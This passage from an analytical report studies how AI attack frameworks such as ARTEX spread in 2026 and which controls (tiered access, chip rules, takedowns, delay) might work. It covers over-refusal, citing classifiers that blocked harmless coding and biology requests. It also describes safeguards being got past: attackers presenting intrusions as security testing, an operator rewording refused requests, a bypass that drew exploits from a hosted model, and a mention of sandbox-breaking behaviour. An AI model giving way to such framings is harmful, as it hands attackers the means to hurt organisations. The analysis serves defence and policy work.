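| Intezer, via The Hacker News | Final week, to 24 November | ARTEX consoles | About 4,200 |
| Intezer, via The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | ARTEX consoles | 8,427 |

The two figures of 4,200 match only by coincidence. ARTEX made up around 70% of the consoles Shadowserver saw on most days, which would be roughly 2,600 to 2,900 in late November. Intezer counted over a week and included renamed forks. The median console stayed online for eight days, so a weekly count includes many consoles that were never online at the same time. Greig notes that the FBI alert cites Censys's research, so the FBI's figure probably comes from Censys, as Lake's does, and is not an independent check. All the counts miss consoles behind firewalls.

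### Whether the withdrawal caused the rise

The spread of ARTEX was already speeding up before it was withdrawn, so the timing alone doesn't show that the withdrawal backfired, perhaps by drawing attention to it. Intezer found 831 consoles from before the withdrawal. Fewer than 10 a week had appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 must have appeared between the end of August and 8 October, at an average of about 150 a week.

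Very different weekly patterns could produce that average. If arrivals started at 10 a week at the end of August and grew by a constant factor, they would have had to slightly more than double each week to reach the right total. That growth would give about 400 arrivals in the fifth week and 860 in the sixth. The sixth-week figure is almost the level Intezer saw after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal need not have added any arrivals. If arrivals had instead held steady at 150 a week throughout September, the jump to at least 900 would suggest that something changed in early October. Weekly figures for September would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

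Arrivals then stayed between 900 and 1,300 a week. If they had kept doubling, they would have reached tens of thousands a week by late November. The withdrawal may have slowed the spread, or there may have been few people left who wanted to install ARTEX.

An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal and could have brought in new users regardless of the withdrawal. But of the consoles with a readable title, only 19% were in English, while 80% were in Chinese. If the rest had the same mix, there were about 1,600 English consoles. Even if all of them appeared after the withdrawal, they would account for only about a fifth of the new consoles in that period.

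The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of the withdrawal, because the developer withdrew ARTEX after reports of abuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group then published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for defenders, on 30 October. Lake's count followed on 5 November and the FBI's alert on 13 November. None of this later publicity seems to have pushed weekly arrivals outside the range they had already reached.

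Interest kept growing, however. By 24 November, users had made more than 6,900 forks of the English translation, an average of about 150 a day. On 20 November, a new fork appeared about every two minutes, a rate of about 720 a day. The translation also had nearly 18,500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. The original had received at most about 2,000 in its first ten weeks. Forking or starring a project takes one click, so these numbers are better evidence of curiosity than of use.

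Some of the people curious about ARTEX were defenders. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes installing ARTEX at the company Baldur Security, connecting it to GLM-5.3 and giving it the company's own web address as a target. Joensen then tricked ARTEX into attacking the machine it was running on. Many of the consoles Intezer counted belong to researchers and security testers like Joensen, but nobody seems to know how many. Their share probably rose after the withdrawal, as more security companies wrote about ARTEX.

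Intezer also counted internet addresses, so an attacker who moves a console to a new server counts twice. If every console that disappeared had moved, the true total would be closer to 4,200 than to 8,427. Moves could especially exaggerate the later rise, because a larger group of users produces more new addresses each week even if nobody joins it.

Comparison with other frameworks gives little reason to blame the withdrawal. Shadowserver saw the number of exposed consoles for one of them, PentestCode, triple to over 600 on 23 November, while that framework was still openly available. A jump that sudden may reflect one person setting up many copies, or a change in what the scanner could detect.

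CyberStrikeAI may soon provide a better test of whether withdrawing a framework attracts users. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought the framework in late September and withdrew it in November because attackers were using it. Users had already made over 1,300 forks, and independent copies remain online. Shadowserver counted about 500 exposed CyberStrikeAI consoles in late November. If the withdrawal attracts users, that number should rise much faster than the numbers for frameworks that are still available.

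Intezer's count is strong evidence that the withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX, but weak evidence that it made the spread worse.

### What an ARTEX user still needs

Like a customer of the exploit kit Blackhole, an ARTEX user gets only part of what an attack requires.

| What an attack requires | Where an ARTEX user gets it |
|---|---|
| Software that directs the agents | A free download |
| A model | A paid account, an open-weight model or stolen access |
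| A target and an objective | The user chooses them |
| A way to profit from the intrusion | The user's job |

ARTEX has no model of its own. According to the FBI, it can connect to closed models such as Claude and GPT or to Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Attacker-controlled consoles used Chinese models most often, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no obvious safeguards when users presented the work as security testing. Hughes and colleagues had found that safeguards on mainstream models frustrated many forum members. Those safeguards are less of an obstacle when a framework works with almost any model, because the user can switch to one that refuses less often. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so an attacker may lose little capability by switching.

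Some attackers don't pay for the models they use. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes a report by Amazon that attackers used ARTEX to steal login details for AI models, then used the stolen access to run further attacks. This can sustain itself like a simple contagion. Suppose a stolen account works for five days before its owner notices, and agents using it find a new account every four days. Each account then yields 1.25 replacements on average, so the attacker's supply grows. If owners cut off access after three days, each account yields only 0.75 and the supply runs out. These numbers are invented, and Amazon's finding shows only that some attackers have used stolen access to steal more.

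An attacker can steal access from victims without knowing any other attacker, but one who buys it can be cheated. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold accounts, and in 2026 they saw a marked rise in sellers who took money for Claude access they didn't have. A cautious buyer might want several recommendations before paying, which would make the spread of bought access more like complex contagion. But nobody has shown that buyers wait for recommendations, and most people have little reason to take the risk when cheap Chinese models are available.

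People still choose the targets. In Sabin's account of ARTEX and Cairn, another open framework, the user provides a target and an objective, and the agents plan the attack, share what they find and change tactics when something fails. Choosing badly wastes money on computing power or attracts the police. The DFIR Report found that the attacker behind the 900 automated break-ins had sorted through the victims and checked the stolen data before deciding which ones to pursue.

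### Whether the users are beginners

The FBI says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. The Italian government's cybersecurity agency says that attack frameworks in general help even loosely organised attackers. If they are right, frameworks replace skill as well as supply tools, and the number of people able to do serious harm could rise very quickly.

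Most of the users that investigators have identified don't look like beginners. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* that their company, Wiz, caught Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, trying to use ARTEX to attack software suppliers. Sabin reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw one group aim ARTEX at more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. Sabin also reports that Palo Alto Networks found Chinese-speaking hackers using Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September.

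Experienced criminals have built similar systems for themselves. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operation that worked with two established ransomware groups and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. Its records contained 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. An operator wrote a separate prompt for each victim, reviewed every step the AI proposed, and reworded requests when a model refused. Someone without the skill to judge those steps would gain little from reviewing them. However, this operation used its own framework, Phantom, and ARTEX is meant to need much less supervision once the user sets the objective.

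These cases are also a biased sample. Security companies can most easily identify groups they already follow, so an unknown beginner who breaks into a company may never appear in a report as a beginner. Investigators learned about the ransomware operation and the 900 break-ins because the attackers had left servers open, so the sample over-represents careless attackers, who are not necessarily unskilled. We can therefore conclude from these cases that skilled attackers adopted frameworks, but we can't rule out that many beginners did too.

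A rise in attacks does not necessarily mean that more groups have gained the ability to carry them out, since the same attackers could be doing more. McCarthy and Ramati reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents during the first three weeks of November. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, but the growth may well be real. If 100 groups each go from attacking two organisations a month to attacking 20, attacks rise tenfold although no new group has gained the ability. The group CrowdStrike described, which targeted about 18 organisations a day, fits this explanation. The FBI likewise says that ARTEX lets small groups run larger campaigns than they previously could.

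Installing a framework is also far more common than being seen to attack with one. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 addresses running AI attack frameworks sent traffic to decoy servers that Shadowserver runs to record attacks. That is equivalent to about 2% of the roughly 4,200 consoles exposed on 23 November. The true share of attackers must be higher, because many will have attacked chosen organisations instead of whatever they came across, or attacked from other addresses, but treating every console as an attacker would be a mistake.

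Another reason the number of exposed consoles is a poor guide to harm is that a few competent users may do more harm than thousands of people who install a framework out of curiosity. Cairn had fewer than 100 exposed consoles in late November, yet hackers had already used it against at least 19 organisations and, according to Google, in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector.

### What one download was enough for

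The software itself needed only one contact to spread, because a single download supplied all of ARTEX and the user didn't have to know anyone who already had it. Forks spread it further in the same way. By 12 November, attackers were using a fork called AntiFox to steal access to cloud computing accounts, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*. Later that month, Shadowserver saw the number of exposed AntiFox consoles grow from a handful to around 200 within a week.

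ARTEX spread slowly at first, with fewer than 10 new consoles a week in August. If a fixed fraction of interested people had downloaded it each month, the first weeks would have been the busiest. Word of mouth may have sped up its spread, as in simple contagion. News of successful attacks could also have done so, as could the star count that GitHub shows every visitor. Some people may have installed ARTEX only after hearing about it several times. They had some reason to hesitate, since ThreatBook warns that unofficial copies of its own framework may be unsafe, and Joensen showed that a target can turn ARTEX against its user. But nobody has recorded which mentions each user saw or when, so there is no exposure curve to test for reinforcement.

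Getting a model was also easy, since one account with a hosting company is enough. There is no comparable evidence that skill spread from user to user. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners were still struggling in the first half of 2026, but their data end at about the time ARTEX appeared. The skilled groups that adopted frameworks presumably already had most of their skill.

This could still suddenly increase the number of capable attackers. In the invented population used earlier, giving tooling to everyone with a model roughly tripled the number of capable actors, and all the new ones were already skilled. When the tooling also replaced skill for half of those who lacked it, almost half the population became capable. The FBI's description of ARTEX is closer to the second case, but the users identified so far fit the first. Investigators could start to distinguish the two cases by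 recording how many of the people behind ARTEX attacks had broken into a system before.

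## Which proliferation controls work under each kind of spread

The contagion models give different advice about where to intervene, so a control that stops one kind of spread may hardly affect another.

### What each model recommends

For simple contagion, the advice depends on R₀, the number of people to whom an early adopter passes the thing on before dropping out. This is β/γ in the earlier equation. A control that cuts transmission by a fraction c lowers R₀ to R₀(1 − c), and the spread dies out once that is below 1, which requires

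c > 1 − 1/R₀

If each early adopter converts three others (R₀ = 3), a control must cut transmission by more than two thirds to stop the spread. Halving transmission would still lower final adoption from 67% to 33%. But people who have copied weights almost never drop out, so they can keep sharing them indefinitely. R₀ then has no upper limit, and anything short of a complete block only slows the spread.

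Removing some sources reduces spread much more than removing others. Suppose that in a randomly connected network, 95% of people have four contacts and 5% have 40, and anyone with a capability has a 20% chance of passing it to each contact. An early adopter who got it from a contact passes it to about 3.1 others on average, because contagion tends to reach people with many contacts. Removing a random 5% of people lowers this to 2.9. Removing the 5% with 40 contacts lowers it to 0.4, so the contagion dies out.

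Controls on threshold contagion should target wide bridges, the sets of ties that let it spread between communities. If people adopt only after two of their contacts have, a bridge of three ties is just wide enough, so cutting any one of them stops the spread. A simple contagion could still cross until all three were cut. Police would therefore do better to close the channels where two criminal communities overlap than to pursue the most prominent member of either. This advice assumes strict thresholds, because a few people who adopt after one contact could carry the spread across a narrow bridge.

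Cutting ties can also backfire if people decide whether to adopt based on the share of their contacts who have. Someone with a threshold of 20% will not adopt if one of their ten contacts has. If a forum closes and that person loses touch with five of the non-adopters, the share rises to one in five, which meets the threshold.

In the group model, the timing of a control matters most. With a group rate of 2.5 and a pair rate of 1.2, a control introduced while adoption is rare only has to bring the pair rate below 1, a cut of 17%. Once adoption is widespread, the control must bring the pair rate below about 0.66, a cut of 45%. A pair rate of 0.8 would keep a small number of adopters from growing but would not reverse widespread adoption.

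A single operation can end group spread if it removes enough adopters, because adoption dies out by itself once it falls below the critical mass. At a pair rate of 0.8, adoption settles at about 53% and the critical mass is about 15%, so the operation would have to turn 72% of adopters back into non-adopters at once. If the authorities acted when adoption was at 20%, removing about a quarter of adopters would be enough. In a simple contagion with R₀ above 1, the remaining adopters would rebuild the spread after any such operation. The approach works only for things that people can lose, since the group model without dropouts has no critical mass.

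### Studies of containment in groups

A few studies have simulated how to contain a contagion on a hypergraph, a network whose links can join three or more people. *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who keep forming new pairs and groups of three. At a chosen moment, a share of these people, picked at random, became immune. The share needed to end the contagion was larger when 60% of people were already infected than when 1% were, and it rose markedly the longer immunisation was delayed. When the share immunised was just below the one needed, the contagion remained widespread.

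Han and colleagues also score each person by how much they add to the immediate growth of the contagion:

2β₁a₁ + 3β₂ρ(1 − ω)a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are how often the person starts pair meetings and three-person meetings, and β₁ and β₂ are the infection rates in each. The share of people infected just before immunisation is ρ, and the share who become immune is ω. As in the earlier group equation, groups matter more as infection becomes common. With the rates from one of their simulations, starting a group meeting adds more than starting a pair meeting once about 4% of people are still infected after immunisation. The best early targets are therefore people with many one-to-one contacts, and the best late targets are people active in groups.

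Other methods target whole groups. *Effective epidemic containment strategy in hypergraphs* (2021) selects the groups whose members are most likely to be infected all at once. *Adaptive Epidemic Dynamics on Hypergraphs with Group-Level Immunization and Rewiring* (2026) ranks groups by how much infection they spread and recalculates the ranking at every step.

These methods would be hard to use against criminals, because investigators seldom know who belongs to which group or who has adopted the capability. Han and colleagues partly address this with a version that samples a few people and looks only at their contacts. The authorities also have no equivalent of a vaccine. They can arrest people or close their channels, but either step may prompt the rest to regroup.

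### Which ingredient to target

If actors hold the three ingredients independently, cutting the number who hold any one of them by 10% also cuts the number of capable actors by 10%. In the invented population used earlier, where 90% have weights, 30% have tooling and 5% have skill, the capable share would fall from 1.35% to about 1.2% in each case. But this would mean taking weights from 9% of all actors, or skill from only 0.5%. The scarcest ingredient therefore looks like the best target, as long as someone can take it away and actors can't easily replace it.

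| Ingredient | How scarce it is | What could replace it | Whether anyone can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Common | Another open model | No |
| Full access to a leading hosted model | Scarce | An open model, months later | Yes, by closing the account |
| Exploits | Reliable ones are scarce | Another exploit | Yes, by patching the flaw |
| AI attack frameworks | Free to download | Another framework | No |
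| Practical skill | Scarce for difficult tasks | AI, for some tasks | No |

Hosted access is probably the best target for controls while hosted models are well ahead of open ones. Exploits are the next best, because one patch can disable every copy of an exploit on the machines that install it. Skill is scarce but cannot be confiscated, so controls can only make it harder to acquire. Frameworks and copied weights are the worst targets.

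Overlap between the ingredients complicates this ranking. If a rule stops only unskilled people from getting weights, it removes nobody who was already capable.

Substitution can defeat the strategy. In the earlier example, where tools replaced skill for half of those who lacked it, cutting the number of skilled actors by 10% would reduce the number of capable actors by only about 0.5%, because most capable actors no longer rely on skill. A 10% cut in tooling would still reduce the number of capable actors by 10%, but the tools are now free to download. Similarly, if four in five people who lose access to a closed model can switch to an adequate open one, a 10% cut in access becomes a 2% cut.

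### Withheld and tiered models

Real measures differ in what they restrict and in the kind of spread they suit.

| Measure | What it restricts | Kind of spread it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or delaying weights | Model access | Simple, where one release is enough | The weights leak, or another developer publishes a similar model |
| Tiered access | Model access | Simple, from a source that can cut users off | Users bypass safeguards, steal accounts or switch to open models |
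| Chip rules | Computing power, a background condition | Spread from a few large developers | Training gets cheaper, and copied models need few chips |
| Withdrawing software | Tooling | Simple, from one main source | Copies remain |
| Arrests | Tooling and skill | A market with few sellers, or a group near its critical mass | Rivals replace the seller |
| DNA synthesis screening | Materials, a background condition | None, because buyers need a supplier | A supplier doesn't screen |
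| Limits on publishing methods | The written part of skill | Simple, through documents | The method is already public, or AI supplies it |

Withholding weights works only while every developer with a similar model does the same. The United States briefly planned to control exports of some weights under its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Commerce Department announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, the department formally removed the export control category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

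Tiered access withholds certain abilities instead of a whole model. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed queries on some risky topics to a weaker model. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps this division and lets organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

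Users of a hosted model can share their account, but they have no copy of the model to pass on. A method for bypassing the model's safeguards, however, can spread like a file, through a single contact. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found such a method. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide an exploit. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

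Anthropic said a new classifier, a program that screens requests, blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through, independently of one another, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. But a developer can close an account long before then, and Anthropic said any answers that got through would lack the detail an attacker needs. The developer can also fix a bypass for all users at once, which it can't do for copied weights.

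Safeguards also block legitimate work. Poireault notes that the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests of Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic considers the protection no weaker. If the protection is no weaker, much of the earlier blocking was unnecessary.

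AISI's tests give a rough idea of how much time the tiers gave vetted defenders. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days after Anthropic announced Mythos 5, and the model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Defenders therefore had a head start of just under five months against that kind of attack, but they lost nearly three weeks of it to the export controls.

### Chip rules

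The United States both loosened and tightened its chip controls in 2026. In January, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China, including Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In November, it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions.

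The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works with. Data centres that share work over a network can count as one. Morrison Foerster adds that existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence, and that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need a licence too.

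This threshold is far too high to stop someone from running a copied model. About ten H200s have enough memory to hold Kimi K3, so the threshold is some 75 times what one copy needs. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner says she thinks chip controls are much more realistic for restricting whichever models are most advanced at the time than for restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Her reason is that the most advanced models need enormous computing clusters, while a fixed capability gets cheaper every year.

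Efficiency gains also weaken a fixed threshold. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% interval: 5.3 to 13 months). At that rate, in two years the same chips could train a model that would take about seven times as much computing power today, with a range of 3.6 to 23 times across the interval.

The rule could still delay attackers indirectly. Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models, and if they have less computing power, their models may fall further behind closed ones. The companies could partly make up for having less computing power through distillation or more efficient training.

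### Takedowns, materials and publications

The evidence on takedowns mostly fits the models. Withdrawing ARTEX removed the main source but none of the copies, and the number of installations kept rising. The arrest of Blackhole's author disrupted more attackers because many were renting the kit, but they could switch to rival kits. An arrest should do the most lasting damage when the seller has no close competitor, or when a crew's skill depends on its members working together and the rest can't work without the person arrested.

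In biology, the most promising controls may be on materials. The argument is that an attacker needs materials however good the AI's advice is, and nobody can post materials on a website. One such control is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check orders and customers for signs of danger. Toner mentions screening only as an example of a defence that might help, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Neither essay gives evidence of how often screening stops anyone.

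Control at this later stage also works when nobody can observe the model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models running on local hardware make it impossible to detect misuse or enforce safeguards, so governments can no longer rely on a system like nuclear inspections. A DNA supplier can still refuse a suspicious order without knowing which model the customer used.

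Limits on publishing dangerous methods must take effect before publication, because documents spread as easily as model weights. How much these limits help depends on what else a reader needs to use the method. In Collins's study, laser builders who had only written sources failed, so censoring those articles would have prevented little. But an AI model can help people apply a published method without a teacher, so limits on new publications may matter more than they used to, though they also keep information from defenders.

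Such limits have a difficult political history. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The eventual law covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted encryption software, then abandoned many of the restrictions after court rulings and executive decisions. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

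### The case for delay

Supporters of strict nonproliferation argue that many people want to cause mass harm, that advanced AI could soon help them do it, and that a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts all of this but disagrees that access should be restricted indefinitely.

Even a temporary restriction can prevent harm. Suppose a new defence takes 24 months to build and, without the restriction, attackers would get a dangerous capability immediately. A five-month delay shortens the exposed period from 24 months to 19. If attacks come at a steady rate, that prevents about a fifth of them. The benefit could be larger for biological threats, because vaccinating people takes longer than installing a software patch.

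Pilz and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at the companies with the most computing power, so governments can supervise those few companies and require them to test for such capabilities and share the results. How well society can protect itself depends on the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious actors. For capabilities that strongly favour attackers, Pilz and colleagues recommend preparing ways to restrict the spread early.

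Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might help power companies rework their security, build the newest models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment or improve disease monitoring. Toner supports better forecasting, which lets preparation begin sooner, and limited measures to lengthen the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a necessary complement to restricting capabilities.

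The value of a buffer depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix a fraction p of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, the share they have fixed after m months is

1 − (1 − p)^m

| Length of buffer | Fixed at 10% a month | Fixed at 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27% | 49% |
| 5 months | 41% | 67% |
| 7 months | 52% | 79% |
| 24 months | 92% | 99.5% |

In this example, doubling the speed of repairs makes a three-month buffer almost as useful as a seven-month one. Toner expected the best capabilities to reach a gaming computer within a couple of years, but the lags measured in 2026 for open models in cybersecurity were mostly four to seven months. Anthropic has used some of this time to help defenders. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and a way for business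 customers to scan their own code with Mythos 5.

### The case against controls

Critics reply that controls leak, which helps attackers while law-abiding defenders go without. After the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 100 security experts asked it to reverse the decision. They wrote that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese models were only months behind (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*). Stan (2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*) reports the argument that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was filling the gap.

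That is a strong argument against withdrawing a model from everyone, but a weaker one against tiered access, which tries to give defenders the model first. Schools, hospitals and small companies may still lack the staff to apply for access or use it well. Tiered access also lets AI companies decide which security firms get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry.

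Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about governments. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. A government that wanted to stop the spread, rather than delay it by months, would have to restrict open models, license new ones and perhaps control what researchers can publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could then defeat all these controls, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on them instead of strengthening its defences.

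Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Software tools that are far better than people at finding certain flaws have been free for years, and defenders used them to their advantage, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, that teenagers once brought down leading websites, and that the US government has a poor record of funding and coordinating this kind of work. That record weakens their case, because resilience can't protect anyone when controls fail unless someone has built it.

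The two sides partly agree. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time, and Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a while. They differ from supporters of strict nonproliferation mainly on what to do once a few months of delay are no longer enough. The answer may differ by field. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a short delay to find and patch flaws, but longer restrictions would deprive them of tools. In biology, preparation can take years, which makes delay more valuable, but controls on materials may be easier to sustain than controls on models.

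A buffer can also disappear without warning. Toner notes that someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Developers could no longer withhold those models, and defenders would have only the preparations they had already made.
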